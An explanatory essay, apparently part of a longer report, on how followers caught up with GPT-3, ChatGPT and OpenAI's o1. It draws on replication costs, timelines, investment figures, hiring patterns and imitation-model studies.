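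GPT-3's design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, so most of the improvement came from scale. This was surprising because, earlier in 2020, other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size raised the LAMBADA record by only 1.5 per cent, and had concluded that making models and datasets many times larger was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues found that prediction error kept falling along nearly the same curve as they increased training compute a further hundredfold.

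The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most observers, himself included, were surprised that the returns to scale had not diminished. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Large companies already knew that they could build a bigger language model if they paid for it, and they learned from GPT-3 that doing so was worth the money.

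OpenAI disclosed the number of layers, the width, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. It also disclosed the share of the training data that came from each source. A filtered crawl of the web supplied 60 per cent, but the paper lists two of the other sources only as "Books1" and "Books2". OpenAI did not release the trained parameters, the training software or the dataset. Outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's online service.

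The GPT-3 paper attracted little public attention on its own. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype, according to Toby Shevlane, a researcher who interviewed its staff. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak, which came in the week of 19 July, after early users of the online service posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Followers who read the paper in May had the method, but many people outside the field understood its value only after seeing the July demonstrations.

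### Who followed

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, formed in 2020 to replicate GPT-3. It trained increasingly large models, all smaller than GPT-3, called GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. It first used computing time that Google gave to researchers, then chips lent by CoreWeave, a cloud company. CoreWeave wanted someone to test its hardware and show it what training a large model required. Meta was the only other developer known to have set out to replicate GPT-3 itself.

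The other followers were emulators. Some wanted a model for Chinese or Korean, and others wanted one larger or better than OpenAI's. The table lists the main models in order of announcement. Its last column gives the judgement of Ben Cottier, who studied these models in 2022.

| Model | Developer and sponsors | Announced | Parameters | Kind of attempt | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
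| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI, Google | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Step towards replication | Not rated |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peking University, Peng Cheng Laboratory | April 2021 | 207 billion | Emulation in Chinese | Worse |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | Emulation in Korean | Plausibly as good |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI, Google | June 2021 | 6 billion | Step towards replication | Not rated |
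| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | Emulation | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | Emulation in Chinese | Probably as good |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Emulation | Better |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 260 billion | Emulation in Chinese | Probably as good |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, CoreWeave | February 2022 | 20 billion | Replication, well short of full size | Worse |
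| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Replication | Similar (later withdrawn) |
| BLOOM | BigScience, Hugging Face, French state agencies | July 2022 | 176 billion | Multilingual emulation | Similar (later withdrawn) |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 billion | Emulation in Chinese and English | Better |

The ratings of the Chinese and Korean models are rough because no common test compared them with a mainly English model. Cottier often had to infer quality from training compute.

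Size is also a poor guide to quality. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. PanGu-α used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Its developers may have run out of time or money, or hit a technical problem they couldn't fix.

The sponsors also differed a good deal in wealth. Naver had assets of about $13 billion. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had reportedly raised $34.5 million before it announced a model that probably cost several million dollars to train. BigScience, an open research collaboration led largely by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about $3.4 million. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Chinese government sponsors, helped with PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

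### Seven months to a better model, 23 to a replication

The most detailed account of these followers is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Cottier finished in late 2022. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 people, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and surveyed others announced up to September 2022.

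Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and was trained to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP and enough data to roughly follow the known relation between scale and performance. In *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, he calls training compute a flawed proxy for ability, because a developer can waste any amount of it. Thirteen models met the definition, again including GPT-3, but PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B did not.

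DeepMind finished training Gopher, which Cottier counts as a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, though it waited a year to publish. Gopher beat the best previous results on 100 tasks, 81 per cent of those on which DeepMind made the comparison. Cottier counts seven months from the announcement of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training. However, Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put DeepMind about 14 months behind.

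Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the original. Cottier required a replica to have the same architecture and to score within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, so it only just qualified.

Meta's own results were mixed. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reported that OPT-175B and GPT-3 performed about equally on ten of sixteen tasks when the prompt contained no examples. With one or more examples in the prompt, OPT-175B did worse on average. This shortfall mattered because learning from examples was the ability that had made GPT-3 remarkable. Zhang and colleagues suspected that differences in how the two teams ran the tests explained part of the gap.

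Cottier changed his mind after readers pointed out evidence that OPT-175B was noticeably weaker than GPT-3 in practice. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely to be significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He also wrote that, if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. On that view, it took 23 months for someone to complete and publish a full-size attempt, and longer for anyone to produce an equally good replica.

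EleutherAI's attempt stopped much earlier, with GPT-NeoX-20B using an estimated 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. One line in Cottier's study inverts the ratio, describing this figure as "roughly 3x that of GPT-3". A footnote gives a lower estimate of 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's compute.

Accounts differ on why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters. Cottier blamed a lack of chips, citing CoreWeave's budget and a worldwide shortage. Sid Black, the model's main developer, told him that the team could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips, but later put the chance that it had the necessary talent at 40 to 50 per cent. Another EleutherAI participant replied to the study that the group had chosen to stop there. Both accounts could be true, since a group relying on borrowed chips may reasonably settle for a smaller model. But if stopping was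 a choice, GPT-NeoX-20B is weaker evidence that outsiders could not have reproduced GPT-3.

### Why the copy cost less

Cottier estimated what GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost in computing. The ranges in brackets are his 90 per cent intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
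| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| From start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The cost of the final run fell to about a seventh, and the cost of the whole project fell to about an eighth. Knowing that GPT-3 worked can't explain the cheaper final run, because that run is an execution cost.

Most of the fall in cost came from newer chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the A100, which can do 2.5 times as many operations per second and has more than twice the memory. By 2022, cloud companies charged about the same for each. More memory also lets developers spread a model over fewer chips, which reduces the time spent moving data between them. Cottier thinks the A100 can be up to six times as efficient for this work.

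Public software also helped. Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, a set of programs for splitting a large model across many chips, and in 2021 its researchers explained how to extend the method to thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience used Megatron-LM. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI got 21 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed and Meta got 47 per cent, although developers may measure this differently.

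Together these figures imply that GPT-3 took about 3.3 million chip-hours and OPT-175B about 810,000, a fourfold fall, even though OPT-175B needed somewhat more arithmetic. *BLOOM* (2022) reports a similar fall in energy use, from 1,287 megawatt-hours to 324. Meta claims that OPT-175B had a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint, but that figure also reflects cleaner electricity. The sevenfold fall in Cottier's cost estimates is therefore probably a little high, though the range for GPT-3 is easily wide enough to include a fourfold fall.

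The eightfold fall in total cost rests on Cottier's assumption that each project's total was about three times the cost of its final run, with a range from two to five, and not on records of what each company spent on experiments. A follower should save on experiments, but Cottier applied the same multiplier to the leader and the follower, so the comparison can't show whether Meta needed to do less experimenting.

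Evidence about the real multipliers, meaning total compute divided by compute for the final run, is limited. Zhang and colleagues estimated that experiments and smaller models roughly doubled OPT's carbon footprint, which implies a multiplier of about two. For GPT-NeoX-20B it was about 1.5, though one of its developers, Stella Biderman, said that the team had already trained several smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky". A researcher at an industry laboratory told Cottier that a team learning to build such a model from scratch might need ten times as much compute for experiments as for the final run. These figures suggest that followers with good instructions and some practice need less compute for experiments, but nobody outside OpenAI knows its multiplier for GPT-3.

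Cottier also estimates that publishing all of a model's settings saves a replicator about 8 per cent of its total compute, with a range from 1 to 20 per cent. He thinks EleutherAI saved about a month by copying OpenAI's settings instead of testing its own. The lack of public training code added about two months to EleutherAI's work and about two weeks to Meta's. These savings are modest compared with the effect of newer chips.

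The published recipe also led followers to overspend. Following OpenAI's own research on scaling, GPT-3 had a great many parameters and relatively little training data. In March 2022 DeepMind published a better rule, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and number of training tokens D:

Error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula predicts an error of about 2.00. It predicts the same error for a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the smaller model needs about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. Lower error doesn't guarantee better performance on every task, but the formula suggests that Meta, which finished training before DeepMind published the rule, copied an inefficient design.

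### How much sooner DeepMind and Google acted

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to eighteen months. Of the estimates in his study, this one comes closest to measuring the value of an existence proof. A six-month delay would have moved the end of Gopher's training at DeepMind from December 2020 to the middle of 2021.

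He started by asking when the field would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, and averaged three answers:

- Extending the average trend in training compute gave a date 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. He gave this a weight of 30 per cent.
- The largest models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend. Allowing for this gave a date only two months after GPT-3, with a weight of 50 per cent.
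- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory said that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year earlier than otherwise. This had a weight of 20 per cent.

The weighted average is 11 months. Cottier then reduced it to six months, partly because leading laboratories had been taking more interest in language models since 2018. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising.

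The best direct evidence of how GPT-3 affected a follower comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last author of DeepMind's Gopher paper. He said that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". His account suggests that GPT-3 somewhat accelerated work that DeepMind had already started.

The evidence for Google is weaker. Turc said Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent of GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether it would have made this a priority. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months after GPT-3's announcement to train a better model, PaLM, and thinks Google was slower than DeepMind because it had paid less attention to scaling.

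The exact figure of six months is weakly supported. Cottier knew almost nothing about either laboratory's plans in 2020. Most of his calculation measures how early GPT-3 was compared with a trend, not how much it influenced anyone. He counts the safety researcher's remark twice, as one of the three answers and as direct evidence of the acceleration. He also couldn't tell whether the two companies had responded to inside information, the paper or the publicity in July.

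Cottier also estimated that, if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling rules behind it. This restates the first estimate, so it doesn't corroborate it. Cottier concluded that multiple discovery played little part, mainly because nobody announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3. That is reasonable evidence for most of the followers, but less convincing for DeepMind, which was already scaling up its models and didn't disclose Gopher for a year.

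Even so, an effect of some months is plausible and fits the search model. DeepMind and Google had the chips, engineers and data to test a much larger model at any time. They lacked what Cottier calls the insight of how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with scale, which GPT-3 provided. Cottier doubts that the other details OpenAI published made much difference to either company.

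### What everyone else lacked

Most other followers had the insight as soon as they read the paper but still could not act on it. Cottier found that their main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train very large models. He estimates that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries in a typical GPT-3-like project. He was 85 per cent confident that, in the first two years, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a collaboration that included one.

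Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier wrote the total computing budget as

Budget = K × Q × D × P / U

where Q is the compute in the final run, P is the list price of each operation on a chip running at full speed, and D is the fraction of that price the developer pays. U is the fraction of full speed that it achieves, and K is the ratio of all computing to the final run. For GPT-3's training compute on A100 chips at 2022 prices, Q × P is about $820,000.

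An excellent team with its own chips would spend about $1 million if it paid 30 per cent of the list price, ran the chips at half of full speed and used as much compute for experiments as for the final run. A less experienced team would spend about $8.6 million on the same model if it paid 63 per cent of the list price, ran the chips at 30 per cent of full speed and needed five times the final run's compute in total.

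Knowing that GPT-3 works could reduce K, but two of the three differences between these teams concern the price of chips and the skill to use them well. Cottier judged that only the three to seven leading laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total budget of about $2 million. He thought that a team of about four people could have done it with $10 million if they had a combined two years of full-time experience with models of at least a billion parameters.

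He ranked publicity about GPT-3, sponsors who supplied compute, and public software as the three things that most helped followers. Only the publicity came directly from the demonstration that GPT-3 could be built. It could also help followers get compute, because a sponsor who has heard of GPT-3 is easier to persuade.

Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way followers helped one another. A leader keeps its model private, but other developers publish software, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, and each release makes the next copy easier. He thinks public software mattered most, followed by the details that accumulated across many papers.

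Meta trained OPT-175B partly on the Pile, a public dataset that EleutherAI had assembled for its own models. Meta also used Nvidia's software, GPT-3's published settings, and the tokenizer that OpenAI had released with GPT-2. EleutherAI never built a full-size replica of GPT-3, but it contributed to Meta's. A follower in 2022 was therefore learning from two years of other people's work as well as from GPT-3, so a late follower's lag reveals little about the value of the original demonstration.

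### What execution still took

Meta started with about as much help as a follower could get without GPT-3 itself, and still had great trouble training OPT-175B. It released a 114-page logbook that its on-call engineers kept during the run. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company published the logbook so that other researchers could more easily build on its work.

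Meta's training run began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022. It used 992 A100 chips, according to Zhang and colleagues. Hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run manually at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. The team estimated that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

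In *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the logbook, Glenn Lockwood compares the arithmetic the model required with the speed of Meta's chips. He calculates that the run made progress only about 52 to 59 per cent of the time. At full speed without interruptions, it would have taken about 33 days.

Training was also unstable. Sometimes the model's error suddenly rose, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier copy and continue with a lower learning rate. They tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Meta had copied most of GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of such problems, but set the peak learning rate at twice OpenAI's. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether this contributed to the instability.

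Before the successful run, Meta's team abandoned a full-scale attempt when its measurements went wrong and started again with different settings, according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. The team had no time to search extensively for the best settings. Meta knew that a working combination existed because OpenAI had found one, but it still had to find settings that worked with its own chips, software and data.

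Small experiments could not fully prepare the team for this. The abstract for a talk on the project at @Scale, an engineering conference, lists difficulties including small-scale results that did not carry over to the full model and hardware failures that multiplied with the number of machines. A participant in the 2020 workshop on GPT-3 had already compared such projects to particle accelerators, which need many people with different kinds of expertise.

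The Soviet spies in London had found this kind of practical knowledge hard to steal from American plants. OpenAI's paper gave followers the settings of a run that had worked, but described few of the problems its engineers had solved along the way. Meta's logbook gave the next group of followers a daily record of what went wrong and what the engineers tried.

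## ChatGPT and the money and hiring that followed

GPT-3's followers had a published method but mostly lacked the chips and skill to carry it out. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rivals learned little from it about how to build such a program, because OpenAI had published the main method eight months earlier, but they did learn how many people wanted to use one. The launch is therefore a good test of what followers do when they learn little more than that a capability is worth having.

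### The recipe was already public

GPT-3 continues the text it is given, so it may respond to an instruction with more instructions instead of carrying it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in three steps. First, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its responses.

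The datasets were small, with about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the resulting full-size model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3.

OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same method but with slightly different data collection. It did not publish the details of the underlying model, GPT-3.5. But at least two competitors already had something similar. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, which became famous in June 2022 when an engineer at the company said it was sentient. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it.

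### What a million users in five days proved

ChatGPT had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months, according to Bouchard, an AI commentator. On 1 February 2023 OpenAI announced a $20-a-month subscription, which soon showed that some users would pay. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared the chatbot with Netscape Navigator. Web browsers had existed since 1990, but most people discovered the internet only after Netscape appeared in 1994.

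Evidence of demand can make a project worth funding even if it saves the follower nothing on research. In the search model, a follower with a reliable clue spends $30 million on average to find the working approach. Suppose it must then spend $100 million on execution, and that the product will earn $400 million if customers want it and nothing otherwise. A funder who puts the chance of demand at 30 per cent expects $120 million back on a $130 million outlay and so refuses. If a leader's product then proves the demand, the expected profit is $270 million for the same outlay.

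This assumes the follower can still win customers. ChatGPT's popularity proved there was a market for one chatbot, but it gave investors much less evidence of how many companies could share that market.

### Google and Baidu

Google had a lot to lose if people started asking a chatbot instead of searching the web. Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, The New York Times, citing internal memos and recordings, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended" the work of several groups. According to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, Google reassigned people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop AI products before a conference in May. The press called this a "code red". Pichai later said the phrase wasn't his, but Fortune (2023) noted that he didn't deny the episode.

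On 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard soon made a mistake in an advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value (Fortune, 2023). Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had held back because it thought the technology wasn't ready to be a product (quoted in ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*). Pichai later told an interviewer that after ChatGPT he knew "the window had shifted", NDTV reported. Google learned from ChatGPT that the public would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes.

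Pichai has also guessed that if ChatGPT hadn't come out first, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV. On a podcast he mentioned nine months, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, Google would have released a chatbot in late August 2023, and ChatGPT brought Bard forward by about five months. But he had just been talking about the LaMDA episode of June 2022, so he may have meant nine months from then, which is March 2023, when Bard actually came out. He also has an interest in presenting Google as close behind, so his remarks support an effect of a few months at most.

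Baidu, China's largest search company, already had the ERNIE language models. It presented a chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, using recorded demonstrations, and opened it to the public on 31 August after Chinese regulators approved it. Alibaba presented a chatbot in April, ByteDance opened one in August and Tencent followed in September. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), a podcast interview, describes how a handful of start-ups upstaged Baidu, even though it had bet heavily on the technology.

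### The new companies

| Company | Starting point | First public chatbot or model | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Had trained Claude but not released it | Claude, March 2023 | Under 4 |
| Google | Had LaMDA | Bard, March 2023 | Under 4 |
| Baidu | Had the ERNIE models | Ernie Bot, August 2023 | 9 |
| Mistral (France) | Founded April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 10 |
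| Moonshot (China) | Founded March 2023 | Kimi, October 2023 | 10 |
| xAI (United States) | Founded March 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | 11 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Founded July 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | 11 |

These dates say nothing about quality, and they don't measure catching up for Anthropic and Google, which already had chatbots when ChatGPT came out.

The four new companies are better evidence. Each released a model within about eight months of its founding, although these early models varied in purpose and strength. In December 2023, roughly a year after ChatGPT's launch, Mistral released a model that matched GPT-3.5 on most of the tests Mistral reported. By then OpenAI had been selling GPT-4, a much stronger model, for nine months.

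Some of DeepSeek's resources predated ChatGPT. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips, partly for its trading research. ChatGPT may have encouraged the fund to put the chips to a new use.

Other Chinese companies waited longer. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), observed that some laboratories began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, so ChatGPT evidently hadn't been enough to make them start. He also observed that many Chinese companies needed just six months to approach the best open-weight models. These companies had DeepSeek's published methods and weights, so their speed reflects much more than knowing that a Chinese company could succeed.

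### Whether the money would have come anyway

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) puts private investment in generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, at about $2.9 billion in 2022 and $25.2 billion in 2023. Total private investment in AI had been falling since 2021, according to the same report, so investors were moving money towards the kind of AI that ChatGPT had made popular, not showing a general enthusiasm for AI.

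Some of that money would have come without ChatGPT. Two start-ups, Stability AI for images and Jasper for marketing copy, had each raised more than $100 million in October 2022, and GPT-4 gave investors another reason to invest in March 2023. Some companies may also have relabeled their existing work as generative AI.

Much of the money went to OpenAI, the leader. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* lists Microsoft's $10 billion investment in the company among the largest deals of 2023. If the Stanford total includes the whole amount, the deal accounts for 40 per cent of it, and the remaining $15 billion is still about five times the figure for all of 2022. That jump is too large for the earlier trend to explain. ChatGPT seems responsible for a large part of the increase, though the exact share is unknown.

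The increase was also concentrated in the United States. American companies received $67.2 billion of private AI investment in 2023, nearly nine times as much as Chinese companies. In 2025 they received $285.9 billion, 23 times as much, according to Whittaker's *AI and the Economy*. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cautions that private figures understate Chinese spending, because government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

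Chinese technology companies could also pay for AI out of their own budgets. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Of this, $1 billion was for about 100,000 A800 processors to be delivered that year, and the rest was for 2024 (Malay Mail, 2023). The A800 is a version of the A100 with slower connections, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The 2023 batch was about a hundred times the number of A100s that Meta had used to train OPT-175B.

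The orders look like a response to ChatGPT, but Data Center Dynamics reported that the companies were also stockpiling because they feared a ban on the A800, which the American government imposed that October. Nvidia said in Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead. Without the companies' earlier budgets, we can't tell from the $5 billion how much ChatGPT added to their spending.

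### Whom to hire, and what the recruits knew

A company that wanted to know how ChatGPT was made could find the names of people who understood the method on the first page of the InstructGPT paper, which lists 20 authors. According to a footnote, one of them, Amanda Askell, had already moved to Anthropic, so at least one rival had gained some of the know-how months before ChatGPT existed. The launch gave other companies a reason to compete for such people, but didn't add to what those people knew.

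Mistral's three founders did not need ChatGPT to learn how to train a model. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind, and his two co-founders came from Meta, where they had helped write the paper on its LLaMA language models. In June 2023, when Mistral was weeks old and had no product, investors gave it €105 million. They were paying for the team, and they had learned from ChatGPT what such a team might be worth. Similarly, when Elon Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he presented a founding team that included former employees of DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

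In February 2023 Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, made one of the most open appeals for staff. He announced on social media that he would put $50 million into building a Chinese OpenAI, and asked leading researchers to join him. He had no background in AI research. The next month his company, Light Year, agreed to merge with OneFlow, a start-up whose engineers wrote software for training models across many chips. Wang could have learned from the papers on GPT-3 and its followers that he needed such engineers, but not from ChatGPT's popularity.

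DeepSeek shows that followers did not have to recruit from the leaders. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody who worked on its V2 model had returned from overseas, and that the team was mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities.

Staff hired from a leader bring knowledge, but it goes out of date. In an interview published by Schneider and Hauser, the writer Shawn Wang said that ideas spread between companies at San Francisco parties and through departing staff, who are free under California law to join competitors. The investor Alessio Fanelli thought that experience still counted for a lot, because a company needs experts in algorithms, systems engineering and hardware. He gave the example of Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. At the time of the interview, before Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, he judged that they had matched GPT-3.5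 but not GPT-4.

Competition for researchers continued long after ChatGPT's launch. Fortune (2025) reported that dozens of top OpenAI researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that junior researchers earned about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American companies paid about twice as much even after adjustment for the cost of living. By then, companies had years of revenue and several newer models to justify these salaries, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of ChatGPT alone.

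### The cheap imitations of early 2023

Some followers tried to avoid most of the expense by training on OpenAI's outputs. Meta had released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and its weights soon leaked. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. Later that month another group of academics trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared online. Using GPT-4 to rate the answers, they reported that Vicuna had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality.

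In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much such models had really learned. They trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers as equal or better.

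On tests with definite answers, the imitations did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Training after LLaMA | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

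ChatGPT itself scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. The share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent, and they used lists in nearly the same places as ChatGPT. Many crowd workers evidently took confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

Training on 6,000 narrow examples did help with the task they covered, closing almost two-thirds of the gap for the larger model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a follower with an equally good underlying model could easily copy ChatGPT's manner, but that building such a model was the hard part. Alpaca cost so little because Meta had already paid for LLaMA. The Gudibande study covered only small models and a simple training method, and later followers gained far more from their leaders' outputs.

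### Followers who gave up

Many of the companies that raised money in 2023 later dropped out of the competition. Light Year lasted about four months. Wang stepped down because of ill health, and in June Meituan agreed to buy the company for about two billion yuan. Inflection, an American start-up founded before ChatGPT, raised $1.3 billion the same month to build a chatbot. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including two of its three founders. The Chinese start-up 01.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion within eight months, but in early 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it would stop training the largest models.

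Not all of that spending was wasted, since engineers took their experience to other companies and some of the models remained in use. But most of these followers were using similar methods to build the same kind of product, as Dasgupta and Maskin's work on research races would predict, so they learned little from each other's attempts. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2024 that competition among more than a hundred Chinese models had wasted a great deal of computing power, though Baidu was selling one of those models and would have gained from having fewer rivals.

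Even OpenAI, the leader, was not yet profitable. Fortune reported in December 2025 that the company expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year, but was still spending more cash than it took in and hoped to raise another $100 billion. Sam Altman had just declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini was catching up.

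## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1

Rivals learned from OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, that a way of training models worked, whereas ChatGPT had shown them that people wanted a chatbot. OpenAI named the general approach and published the results, but withheld the instructions for reproducing them. About four months later, two Chinese companies matched o1 on a hard mathematics exam, and one of them, DeepSeek, published its method in detail.

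### What OpenAI disclosed

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. By 2022 researchers had found that simply telling a model to think step by step improved its answers. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make o1 better at writing such chains. It said the model had learned to detect its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop approaches that weren't working.

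The gains were large on the AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 9 per cent of the 2024 problems on a single attempt. An early version called o1-preview, which OpenAI released that day, solved 45 per cent, and the full version solved 74 per cent. Two graphs showed what drove the improvement. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and it also rose as the model used more compute for each answer. The graphs used logarithmic scales and did not give the amounts of compute.

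OpenAI published o1-preview's chains of thought for several difficult problems, but users saw only a summary. The company said it wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited "competitive advantage", presumably because a rival could have trained a model on the raw reasoning. It did not publish the training problems, how it scored answers, or the model's size.

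Followers therefore knew that such a model could be built and had some clues about how. The announcement named reinforcement learning and chains of thought, and called the training "highly data-efficient". *o1 a technical primer* explains how much outsiders could reconstruct from the announcement, and concludes that o1 used no separate search program and had learned to search within its own text. Others thought it must use one, so the clues reduced the number of plausible approaches but still left more than one. The graphs may have mattered more to the people who controlled budgets, because they suggested that accuracy would keep rising with more spending.

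### From o1-preview to R1

DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics tests. It also published its own graph of AIME scores rising with the length of the reasoning and, unlike OpenAI, let users read that reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that, by DeepSeek's figures, the model came first on three of six tests in a comparison that included o1-preview.

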